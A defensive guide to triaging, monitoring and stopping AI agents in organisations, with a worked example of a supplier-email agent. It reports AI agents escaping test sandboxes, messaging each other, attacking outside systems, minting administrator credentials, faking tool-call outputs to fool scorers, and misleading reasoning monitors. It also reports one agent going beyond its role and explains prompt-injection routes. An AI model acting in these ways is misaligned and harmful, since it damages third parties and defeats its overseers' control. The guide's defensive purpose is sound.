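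The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people at work may do better. An events manager who knows the speakers could well notice a strange email. Fatigue may also not explain all of the fall from 17% to 5%, because testers who clicked without reading would have reached fifty prompts sooner. But even the best figure is low. An approval step that handles dozens of requests a day should not count as strong protection unless the organisation has tested it, which it can do by occasionally inserting a harmless fake request.

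### What an approver needs to see

The prompt "Allow the payment tool to run?" gives the approver no details of the payment to judge. A better prompt would be: "Pay £1,200 to the Grand Hotel, account ending 4471. The account number comes from an email received today and does not match our records. The deposit is non-refundable."

The better prompt contains four things that the approver needs:

- **The action in its final form.** For an email, this means the full text, every recipient and every attachment. The agent's own summary is a poor substitute, since it may be mistaken or, after an injection, misleading.
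- **The real target.** An account or job number means little by itself. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, reviewers that knew the limits but saw only a job's number approved 60% of forbidden cancellations. When they could also see the earlier results that showed whose job it was, they approved 4%. People presumably need the same information.
- **Where the important values came from.** The approver can then see that a stranger supplied the account number.
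- **What cannot be undone.** Approvers can give these requests more time.

The approver also needs to know enough to recognise a request that should be refused. A security analyst may not know whether the company uses this hotel, and the events manager may not recognise a suspicious web address, so it makes sense to send each kind of request to someone who can judge it.

### Whether automated reviewers should take over routine approvals

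In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, in which a model reviews commands, the default for most Claude Code subscriptions. In its experiment, the reviewing model blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that the model allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number caught from 937 with the model alone to 943.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

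Willison objects to this approach, arguing that "in application security 99% is a failing grade" because an attacker will search for the remaining 1%. A model's mistakes are also easier to exploit than a person's, because wording that gets past a reviewing model will probably work at every company that uses that model. In the independent test of vague requests, Claude Code's reviewer approved more than half of the forbidden actions.

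Willison's objection rules out relying on a reviewing model alone for actions an attacker would profit from. It is a weaker argument for manual approval, because people who miss 86% of dangerous commands are not a safer alternative. Anthropic itself says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and recommends that people still check high-stakes changes.

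The best arrangement is probably to start with fixed rules that block actions that should never happen, however convincing the case for them. A reviewing model would then handle the routine actions that remain, and people would approve the few that are both serious and hard to reverse, plus any that the model is unsure about. If the hotel agent sends 200 routine emails a day and the model wrongly stops 0.4% of them, a person would see less than one false alarm a day. Anthropic measured that rate on coding, so the company would have to check it for email, but even a rate five times higher would mean only four false alarms a day.

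### Approving before, undoing soon after, or reviewing later

A person does not have to approve an action in advance to have some control over it.

| | Approve before | Undo window | Review after |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | Nothing happens until someone agrees | The action takes effect after a delay unless someone cancels it | Someone checks completed actions, or a sample of them |
| If nobody looks | The work stops | The action goes ahead | The error stays |
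| Suits | Serious, irreversible actions | Moderate risks that someone will notice quickly | Reversible actions in large numbers |
| Example | Paying a deposit | Emailing a speaker | Editing an internal timetable |

An undo window delays an action so that someone can cancel it before it becomes irreversible. For example, the mail system might hold each message for 15 minutes before sending it. The delay interrupts nobody, but it protects only if somebody is watching, so if the agent works at night, the window should stay open until morning. An undo window also can't help with an action that takes effect at once, such as requesting a web page with private data in the address.

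Reviewing actions after they run takes the least effort and works well when an earlier version can be restored after every change, as with Claude Code's edits inside a project. But it is poor at finding rare errors. If an agent sends 2,000 emails a month, two of them go to the wrong person, and a reviewer reads a random 5%, the reviewer has only about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of the mistakes. The reviewer would find more for the same effort by choosing emails by risk, such as every message to a new recipient or with an attachment.

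## Monitoring approved agents, repeating the triage and stopping an agent

A reviewer approves an agent based on what it could do at the time. The agent may later make a mistake, follow a planted instruction or start doing something new. Somebody has to notice this and be able to stop the agent, which is hard without good records.

### What to log

An investigator must be able to tell the agent's actions from those of its user. Giving the agent its own identity mostly solves this. If the agent has to use a person's account, each log entry for its actions needs a field that marks them as the agent's.

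Clinton reports that Claude Cowork's stream of tool calls records the tool's name, the connector, the call's details, whether it succeeded, how long it took, the user's identity and the session. As of July 2026, Anthropic's formal audit logs did not include Cowork activity, so a company that had not set up this stream would lack that record. ASD's ACSC also wants logs of the information an agent retrieved, changes to its privileges and its exchanges with other agents.

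| What to log | Example | What it shows an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, owner and model version | Hotel agent, events manager, the version in use that day | Who answers for the agent, and whether the model had just changed |
| Who set the task | An events assistant | Whether a person asked for this |
| The call in full | An email with its text, recipients and attachments | What left, and who has it |
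| Result | Sent, failed or blocked | Attempts as well as successes |
| What the agent had read | The hotel's last reply | Where a planted instruction may have come from |
| Approval | Name and time | Whether a person saw the action first |
| Other agents involved | None | Where the task came from or went next |

The last row matters when several agents share a task. ASD's ACSC describes a hypothetical wrong payment that results from a chain of decisions by planning, retrieval and execution agents. Each agent keeps its own log, and nobody can work out which decision caused the error. Recording one reference number for the task in every agent's log would make the chain much easier to follow.

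### Anthropic's incident-response agent

The agent that helps to manage outages and security incidents at Anthropic shows how much behaviour can change while permissions stay the same. Staff called out at night used to open a chat channel, bring in the right people and document everything themselves. Anthropic built an agent to do most of this and gave it three tools:

- read-only access to production logs, which record what the company's live systems are doing and contain no personal data
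- access to Slack, a workplace chat service, to open the incident channel and run the process
- the ability to draft a document for the review afterwards.

Clinton gives the security team's original answers to its four triage questions.

| Question | Answer at approval |
|---|---|
| Untrusted content | None. The logs and Slack were internal, so planting an instruction would take an insider or a compromised account. |
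| Actions | It could read widely but write only new documents and Slack messages. It could not edit, delete, change permissions or contact outside systems. |
| Blast radius | At worst, some mildly sensitive log lines would appear in a channel that was already restricted. |
| Visibility | Every action reached the security team's monitoring system, so anything unexpected would surface in minutes. |

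In November 2025, Anthropic moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or instructions. Immediately afterwards, partway through an incident, the agent asked another agent to write a fix, which it had not done before. It had already found the cause in an error report, and the person responsible had not yet arrived. The reasoning in its logs shows that it judged its task finished and then considered fixing the problem itself. It had no access to the code, but the other agent, which was on Slack, did. The second agent submitted a fix, and a person reviewed it before it went live.

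Several controls still worked. The first agent gained no new permissions, its request appeared in a channel where people were working, and the logs let the team reconstruct what happened. Most importantly, no code could go live without human review. According to Clinton, the worst possible outcome was a proposed code change containing a line from the production logs. Anthropic has since made such requests a regular part of its incident work, with people watching.

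Clinton concludes that controls can work even when an agent's behaviour is unpredictable. This is fair, but the most important control, the code review, applied to the second agent. Had that agent been able to publish its own changes, the same Slack message could have altered live systems. The original answer about actions described the first agent's tools correctly but left out who might act on its messages, which a list of the other agents it could contact would have shown. Clinton also describes reading the logs after the event rather than receiving an alert during it, so the case is weak evidence that monitoring would have caught a harmful request in time.

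### When to repeat the triage

A yearly review could have missed this change for months, and Clinton considers even a quarterly one too slow. It is better to reopen the triage whenever something changes that the original answers depended on.

| Event | What may have changed | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New model or version | The agent may find new uses for old permissions | Acceptance tests, comparing the calls with those of the old model |
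| New tool | It may complete a risky combination | The Rule of Two, and the tier of each action the tool affects |
| New or updated connector | Its abilities or its supplier | What it can reach, and what its token permits |
| New data source | Who can write what the agent reads, and what it could leak | Inputs and data classes |
| New kind of recipient | What the organisation can enforce after sending | The data-sharing decision and external exposure |
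| New agent partner | The agent can now ask for things it cannot do itself | The outward channels of both agents |
| Any incident | A rating or a control may have been wrong | The control that failed, and every other agent that relies on it |

Most of these events require a second look at only a few lines of the action register. A journalist would be a new kind of recipient, but another speaker would not. A new model affects every line. Anthropic's practice of enabling an agent for a small group and watching the logs before expanding access would also suit a model upgrade. ASD's ACSC recommends being able to return to a version known to behave well. Some providers may not let customers choose when to change models, so it is worth asking about this before approval.

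An incident at another organisation can also be a reason to review an agent again. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own test records and found three incidents that nobody had noticed, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

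### Agents under test that reached real systems

Similar disclosures followed from elsewhere. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists cases from that summer involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases are the best documented, and the two companies' supposedly isolated tests failed in different ways.

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into practice software. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to each other, but they could install software from a shared internal store that had internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents left each other messages in the store and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluator METR, found that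 about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents involving its models, one of which it had missed in its first search. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, so they did not have to break out. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's database.

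OpenAI's agents got out through a service they needed, which ran through the boundary. At Anthropic, nobody had checked that there was a boundary. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks its testing partners to verify isolation before every evaluation. It also wants limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims that the internet is unavailable. A business can make the same mistake by telling an agent that every address in a system is a test address, then connecting that system to live email.

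Better wording would not have been enough. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it now also blames the models for being reckless and for interpreting the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

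#### How the tests differ from business use

These tests are a poor guide to how often a hotel agent might hack a hotel, because they were far from ordinary office work. The developers had told the agents to attack something and had switched off safeguards that released models normally have. The agent most responsible for the Hugging Face attack ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) points out that the OpenAI test did not reflect normal deployment, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked a model to carry out a cyberattack.

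They are more relevant to what happens when an agent gets stuck. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had solved. Businesses also set impossible tasks by accident. The agent in the gym incident harmed a stranger during an everyday errand. An agent should have an easy way to report that it cannot finish, and its owner should treat that as an acceptable result. Faulty network settings and shared services are probably at least as common in ordinary companies as in AI laboratories.

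#### Agents that altered their own records

METR also found that about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined contained faked tool calls. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". METR saw only small trials of this kind, and the agents' stated aim was to fool an automated scorer, not people. Its investigators may have missed some cases because they spent only six days at OpenAI and left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

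A log that an agent can alter is weak evidence of what it did. The mail system, the payment firm and the egress proxy keep records that the agent cannot alter, and a reviewer can compare these with the agent's own log. ASD's ACSC recommends such cross-checks. It also advises denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

### Signals of misuse or drift

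Monitoring software can compare an agent with fixed rules or with its own normal behaviour. For the hotel agent, these signs would deserve an alert:

- a burst of messages, or a first message to an unfamiliar domain
- activity when nobody has set a task
- several blocked calls, followed by an attempt to do the same thing another way
- an attempt to read credentials or change its own permissions
- a request to an agent it has never contacted before
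- a difference between what it reports and what the mail system recorded.

Drift, a gradual change in what an agent does, is harder to catch because each day looks much like the one before. ASD's ACSC suggests comparing the agent's current objectives with the approved ones. A simple version is to compare the tools, recipients and data sources the agent used this month with those it used in the month it was approved.

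Some monitors also read the model's written reasoning, which can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it but can also mislead the monitor. When Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on its three main incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. An alert based on actions alone should therefore be enough to trigger a response.

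An alert is of little use if the person who receives it lets the agent continue. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning of the internal network on 27 June. Staff traced it to the test and advised that there was no need to stop. Two weeks after the alert, the agents broke into Hugging Face. Another team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled an alert in July did not grasp what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

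OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot confirm that a severe alert is false within 30 minutes of the alert. Other organisations could usefully copy this rule, because it makes pausing the default when staff are unsure whether an alert is real. For the hotel agent, a false alarm would cause only a short delay.

### Why containment must be faster than for insiders

Clinton compares an agent that no longer does what its owner intends to an insider attack, since both involve legitimate access. Organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident in 2025, down from 86 in 2023, according to DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026). DTEX, a security company, sponsored the research behind that figure. Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) covers 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations. These include incidents caused by careless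 employees and stolen credentials as well as malicious staff, so the comparison with agents is loose.

The difference in speed is so large that this doesn't matter much. In 67 days, a hotel agent that sends 200 emails a day would send 13,400. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

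Some responses therefore have to be automatic. ASD's ACSC recommends rules that restrict an agent's permissions as soon as it behaves unexpectedly. For instance, the mail system could suspend the hotel agent's permission to send after three attempts to email unlisted addresses. A person would then decide whether to restore it.

### The stopping procedure

Clinton advises planning for narrow and wide stops before either is needed. In Cowork, an administrator can disable write actions on one connector, remove access from one group, or switch off connectors for everyone, including in sessions that are already running. A general procedure might be:

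1. Disable one action. If the hotel agent is writing to the wrong people, remove "send" and let it go on reading and drafting.
2. Disable the whole connector if its other actions could do harm or the connector itself may be compromised.
3. Disable agents for one group, such as the events team, if several of them share the fault.
4. Disable all agents if nobody knows how far the problem extends.
5. Revoke the agent's tokens, and replace any other credentials it could have read.
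6. Preserve the logs and a copy of the agent's environment before anyone deletes or rebuilds it.
7. Notify the outsiders affected.

In an emergency, it is safer for a responder to disable everything and restore access later than to try the narrow stops first. The stop must also cover work already under way, such as scheduled runs, requests to other agents, and emails in an undo window, which would otherwise go out after the agent had stopped.

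Revoking an agent's tokens may not cut off all access. On 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised software store offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. It rebuilt the store and resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to the internet. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make new administrator credentials. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. After a serious incident, a team should look for such accounts and copied keys, and find out how the agent got past its restrictions before restarting it.

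### Notifying outsiders and limiting the harm

An organisation cannot rely on outsiders to notice what its agent did. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, identified three incidents the next day, and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it reached had detected anything.

A notice is most useful if it contains details the recipient can check against its own records, such as times, addresses and affected accounts. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about credentials it had found, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. The match helped the companies realise that they were investigating the same attack. If personal data has leaked, the organisation should also tell the data protection officer at once, because the law may require a report to the regulator within days.

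None of these steps recovers leaked data. The registry removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, but the 15 systems had already run it. A company can replace a leaked password but not a speaker's medical history. If it asks a stranger to delete an email, it has to take their word that they did. It can correct a false statement, but some readers may never see the correction.

### Rehearsing the stop

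ASD's ACSC recommends testing the response to a compromised agent in advance. For the hotel agent, the team could make a copy with invented data and let it send email only to mailboxes the company owns. In the test, the copy starts writing to addresses not on its list. The person on duty receives the alert without explanation, preferably at night and while the events manager is unavailable.

The main measurement is the time from the alert to the last message sent. The team should then check that the agent's token no longer works, that no held or scheduled messages went out, and that the logs survived. Using only the logs, it should also try to list every recipient and what each one received. If it cannot do this in a rehearsal, it will not know whom to notify after a real incident.

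The team should repeat the exercise after a major change, because a new connector or partner agent adds something else to switch off.

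## A worked example: triaging an agent that answers suppliers

Suppose a furniture wholesaler receives 400 emails a day from suppliers. Most are about when the company will pay an invoice, and its four clerks spend about four minutes on each reply. The head of accounts asks the security team to approve an agent that would take over this work.

The requested agent would read the shared mailbox, the invoices and the supplier file, which contains bank details. It would call an exchange-rate API, and a company-registry API to check that a supplier exists. It would reply to suppliers and update their payment details when they change banks.

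The first pass uses Clinton's four questions and takes a few minutes. Anyone can write to the mailbox, so nearly everything the agent reads is untrusted. It would act through the clerks' own login. At worst, it could divert the largest supplier's next payment, which is £180,000. Nobody could tell from the mail log which messages were the agent's and which were the clerks'. The agent also has all three properties in the Rule of Two, so it needs a full review, and it will probably have to lose some of its access.

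### Why the design has to assume a successful attack

Suppose 1% of prompt injection attempts against this agent succeed. That is within the range that *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports for different models. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 500 of them all fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 99%.

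An attacker who sent two such emails each working day would reach 500 in about a year, and would have a 50% chance of at least one success after 69. A model ten times as resistant would lower the chance over 500 attempts to 39%, which is still far too high if one success can redirect a payment.

An attack that fails once will often fail again, so real attempts are not fully independent. The table compares measured success rates with the rates expected if attempts were independent. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The others come from the report Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

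| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | At least one success, if independent | At least one success, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2% |

Some tasks are also much easier to attack than others. Anthropic ran an automated attacker 200 times on each of 40 coding tasks, and 0.56% of the attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the attacker would have broken about 27 tasks at least once, but it broke only 13. The gap is not always this wide. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) found that repeated attempts on a small open model were close to independent.

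For the wholesaler, 99% is probably too high if it uses a current model. But it cannot know in advance whether an attacker can break the task of answering suppliers, so it should choose a resistant model and also limit what a successful attack can do.

### Rating the eight external actions

The reviewer applies the tier rule to each action twice, first as requested and then with a control in place. Tier 1 actions are allowed, tier 2 actions are allowed with limits, tier 3 actions require approval, and tier 4 actions are refused.

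| Action | Data it could carry | Recipient | Can anyone undo it? | Baseline tier | Control | Residual tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an exchange rate | Two currency codes and a date | API provider under contract | Nothing to undo | 1 | Fixed address | 1 |
| Look up a company | Any text the agent has read | Public registry | No | 3 | Software sends only the registration number on file | 1 |
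| Reply to an address on file | Any text the agent has read | Known supplier | No | 3 | Software fills a template from that supplier's own record | 2 |
| Reply to a new address | Any text the agent has read | Anyone | No | 4 | Same template, and a clerk approves | 3 |
| Attach a file | Any file in the accounts folder | Known supplier | No | 4 | Only that supplier's payment advice, and a clerk approves | 3 |
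| Accept new terms | A price or a deadline | Known supplier | Only if the supplier agrees | 4 | No template for it, so a clerk answers | 4 |
| Forward an email | Anything in the mailbox | Anyone | No | 4 | Remove the action from the connector and its token | 4 |
| Change payment details | A bank account number | Whoever owns the new account | The record yes, a payment often not | 4 | Remove the permission, so a clerk makes the change | 4 |

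Replying to an address on file shows how a control can change an action's tier. In the form requested, the action could let the agent tell one supplier what a competitor charges. The impact is medium, so the action starts in tier 2, but it moves up to tier 3 because strangers can write to the mailbox, which makes the likelihood high. If software instead fills in the reply from the supplier's own record, the worst plausible outcome is a wrong date for one of that supplier's invoices. The impact is then low, and the action is in tier 2 only because a sent email can't be recalled.

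The reviewer lists changing payment details as an external action. The record is in the company's own accounting system, but the next payment run will send money to whatever account the record contains.

Criminals already make a lot of money this way without agents. In business email compromise, a criminal impersonates a supplier or manager, or takes over their mailbox, to obtain a payment. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, IC3 (2026), counted 24,768 complaints about this fraud in 2025, and an IC3 brochure puts the losses at $3 billion, an average of about $121,000 per complaint. The total includes frauds that don't involve changed bank details, and a few very large losses may raise the average, but these figures easily justify a high impact rating.

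The usual defence is a phone call. Wells Fargo's *Helping you protect your payments as AI changes the fraud landscape* advises businesses to check an emailed change request through a different channel, using contact details already on file, rather than replying to the email. This agent can only send email, so it cannot make that check. It also must not be able to edit suppliers' phone numbers, because an attacker could get a number changed and then answer the clerk's call.

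### How many approvals the team can handle

Suppose a clerk needs two minutes to read a reply, check the recipient and compare the figures with the invoice. Approving all 400 daily replies would take 800 minutes, or 13 hours and 20 minutes. That is half the time the clerks now spend writing the replies.

According to the table, a clerk approves only replies that go to new addresses or carry attachments. If these make up 6% of all replies, the clerk approves 24 a day, which takes 48 minutes.

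The head of accounts might suggest adding a model that checks every reply and sends suspicious ones to a clerk. Suppose three of the 400 replies are harmful and the checker catches all three, but also flags a third of the harmless ones. The clerks would spend nearly four and a half hours a day on about 132 false alarms, and about 98% of the alerts would be wrong. Such a rate is possible, since two of the coding reviewers that Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested with vague requests did about this badly. The wholesaler should test the checker on a week of old emails before letting it send alerts to the clerks.

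Even a manageable number of approvals is weak protection if an agent can keep asking. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a fully compromised agent whose only restraint was a human approver. The agent eventually got a severe action approved in every run, because each request had a small chance of being approved. Limiting it to one request per task reduced this to 17% of runs. When fixed rules also tied each call to the user's task, the rate was zero with or without the request limit. The approver's error rates were assumptions, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. The wholesaler can therefore allow the agent one approval request per incoming email, after which a clerk takes over.

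### One agent with every power, or a reader and a sender

The head of accounts asked for a single agent that reads the emails, opens the supplier file, writes replies in its own words and changes bank details. The security team proposes splitting the work:

1. The reader, an agent with no tools and no access to the supplier file, opens one email and its attachments.
2. It fills in a form with an invoice number, a currency, a language and a type of question from a list of eight.
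3. Ordinary software rejects any value that does not fit its field, and checks that the invoice belongs to the supplier whose address sent the email.
4. The sender, a second agent, receives the form but never sees the email. It looks up the invoice, makes any exchange-rate or registry query, and chooses a template. Software fills in the template and sends it.
5. If the address is new, the software skips the address check in step 3 and holds the reply for a clerk. The sender adds a short note on whether the company seems genuine.

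ASD's ACSC recommends this kind of separation, with defined roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator" and strict controls on what passes between them. As with the second model in CaMeL, a planted instruction can only make the reader enter a wrong value. For example, the agent might send a supplier the status of the wrong invoice, but still one of that supplier's own.

Some evidence supports limits of this kind. Aljumaily and colleagues attacked two small open models and checked every call the models made against fixed rules tied to the task. The models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of the attacks, but the rules let through only 1.3% and 7.7%. All the actions that got through came from one task, in which the agent wrote false content in a report it was allowed to write. The attacks did not adapt to the rules, so a determined attacker might do better. The wholesaler should still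 expect false content in permitted messages to be the main remaining problem, though its templates leave little room for it.

The split makes the system less useful. Suppose 60 emails a day fit no template, because they dispute a delivery, ask several things at once or request a change of bank details. At four minutes each, clerks spend four hours a day answering them.

| | One agent with every power | Reader and sender |
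|---|---|---|
| Worst result of one successful injection | A redirected payment, or the supplier file sent to a stranger | A wrong answer about a supplier's own invoice |
| Emails it can answer | Nearly all 400 | 340 |
| Staff time a day | 13 hours 20 minutes if clerks approve every reply, almost none if they approve nothing | 4 hours 48 minutes, including 48 minutes of approvals |
| What it loses in usefulness | Speed, because every reply waits for a clerk, unless the company accepts the risk | Disputes, unusual questions and any reply that needs tact |

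The wholesaler could also keep one agent, take away its access to payment details and let it write freely to addresses on file. It could then answer disputes, and the clerks would need only the 48 minutes for approvals. But the agent could quote a competitor's price in a reply or promise a payment that nobody had agreed to. A company that charges and pays everyone the same might reasonably accept that risk. The wholesaler negotiates separately with each supplier, so the split suits it better.

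It can recover some of the lost time with a drafting agent for the 60 difficult emails. This agent would see one email and that supplier's record, but could not send anything. If a clerk needed two minutes to correct and send each draft, the four hours would fall to two.

### The decision record

The security team writes down the decision so that someone who was not at the meeting can apply it.

| Field | Entry |
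|---|---|
| Decision | Run the reader and sender for four weeks with 30 suppliers, then extend to all suppliers if the tests still pass |
| Owner | Head of accounts, with a named deputy |
| Remaining risk | A supplier may get a wrong answer about its own invoice. The finance director accepts this. |
| Runs without approval | Exchange-rate and registry lookups, and template replies to addresses on file, up to 450 a day |
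| Needs a clerk's approval | Replies to new addresses and replies with attachments, with one request per incoming email |
| Refused | Changing bank or contact details, accepting terms, forwarding mail |
| Conditions | The two agents have separate accounts. The model provider may not train on the emails. Neither agent can alter the logs. Before any change of bank details, a clerk phones the supplier on a number that has been on file for at least 90 days. |
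| Acceptance tests | No reply reaches an unlisted address without approval, even as a second recipient. The sender's token cannot change a bank account. In 380 emails with planted instructions, no reply contains another supplier's data. Sending stops within a minute of the off switch. |
| Reopen if | The model, a template, a form field or a connector changes; a supplier denies having requested a change of bank details; approvals exceed 40 a day for a week; or any incident occurs |
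| Who can stop it | Any clerk can switch off sending, and the security team can revoke both agents' tokens |

The pilot follows Stanford's advice to start with limited scope, low-risk data and human approvals. Stanford's sample acceptance tests include "no external emails without approval". The wholesaler has to word its own test more narrowly, because the agent sends template replies to known addresses without approval.

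The test uses 380 emails because 380 clean runs would put the upper bound on the true rate at about 1%, with 95% confidence. With only 40 clean runs, the upper bound is 8.8%, according to *DefenseComposer* (2026), a study of combined defences against prompt injection. The emails should vary, because testing 380 copies of one failed attack would reveal little about other attacks.

A few awkward inputs test a fixed rule, such as the recipient check, better than hundreds of ordinary ones. Aljumaily and colleagues collected 33 working variants of their attacks, some of which added a recipient to a list or used a misleading domain name. A simple check would have let through 18 of the 33, and a more careful one six. A check that tied each call to the task would have let through one.

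The recipient check also depends on the supplier file, because the software accepts every address in it. Experts interviewed in Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* recommend keeping the list of suppliers as small as possible and looking for suspicious entries, such as two suppliers that share a bank account. The wholesaler should do both before the pilot starts.

### Two errors in this triage

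#### Treating a known address as a safe recipient

The reviewer assumed that an email from an address on file comes from the supplier. However, ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, warns in *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* that fraudsters are breaking into genuine suppliers' systems and sending invoices from the suppliers' real addresses. They can also use AI to invent supporting evidence, such as a long email thread about the work.

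Suppose a fraudster takes over the largest supplier's mailbox and asks about every open invoice. The agent answers each question correctly, so the fraudster learns that the £180,000 payment is due on Friday. On Wednesday, the fraudster sends new bank details.

A clerk discovers the error by phoning the supplier, who knows nothing about a new account. The log shows 14 replies to that address in one morning, although the supplier usually asks about two invoices a week. The money is safe, but the fraudster has already learned the payment dates. An alert on the unusual number of questions would have exposed the problem sooner.

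The wholesaler should add that alert and limit each supplier to three automatic answers a day. If a supplier denies requesting a change, the wholesaler should stop automatic replies to that supplier's address until the supplier has secured its mailbox.

#### Treating the registry's answer as trusted text

The reviewer considered what a registry lookup sends out but not what comes back. The registry is official, so the action register lists its results as trusted. But companies choose their own names and, in this registry, write their own business descriptions.

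Researchers have found the same weakness in banking assistants. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes how a single bank transfer could have made the bank's assistant deliver a convincing phishing message. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* reports an attack hidden in a payment reference. In both cases, the bank's own system delivered text that an outsider had written.

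An attacker could therefore register a company with an instruction in its description, then email the wholesaler from a new address. The sender never sees the email, but it reads the registry's answer. It cannot change the template or skip the approval, but the instruction could lead it to write the clerk a note falsely describing the company as a long-standing supplier. Auth0's *How to fix five critical AI agent security risks* relays a more serious scenario from OWASP, in which an instruction planted in an invoice leads a finance agent to recommend an urgent payment to the attacker.

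The acceptance tests would miss this error because they plant instructions only in emails. A careful clerk might notice that the note mentions past orders missing from the supplier file. A more reliable way to find the error is to replace the registry with a test copy, put an instruction in one company's description and read the note the sender writes.

To fix this, ordinary software should read the registry's response and pass on only whether the registration number exists and whether the company is still active. The clerk should see those two facts instead of the sender's note.
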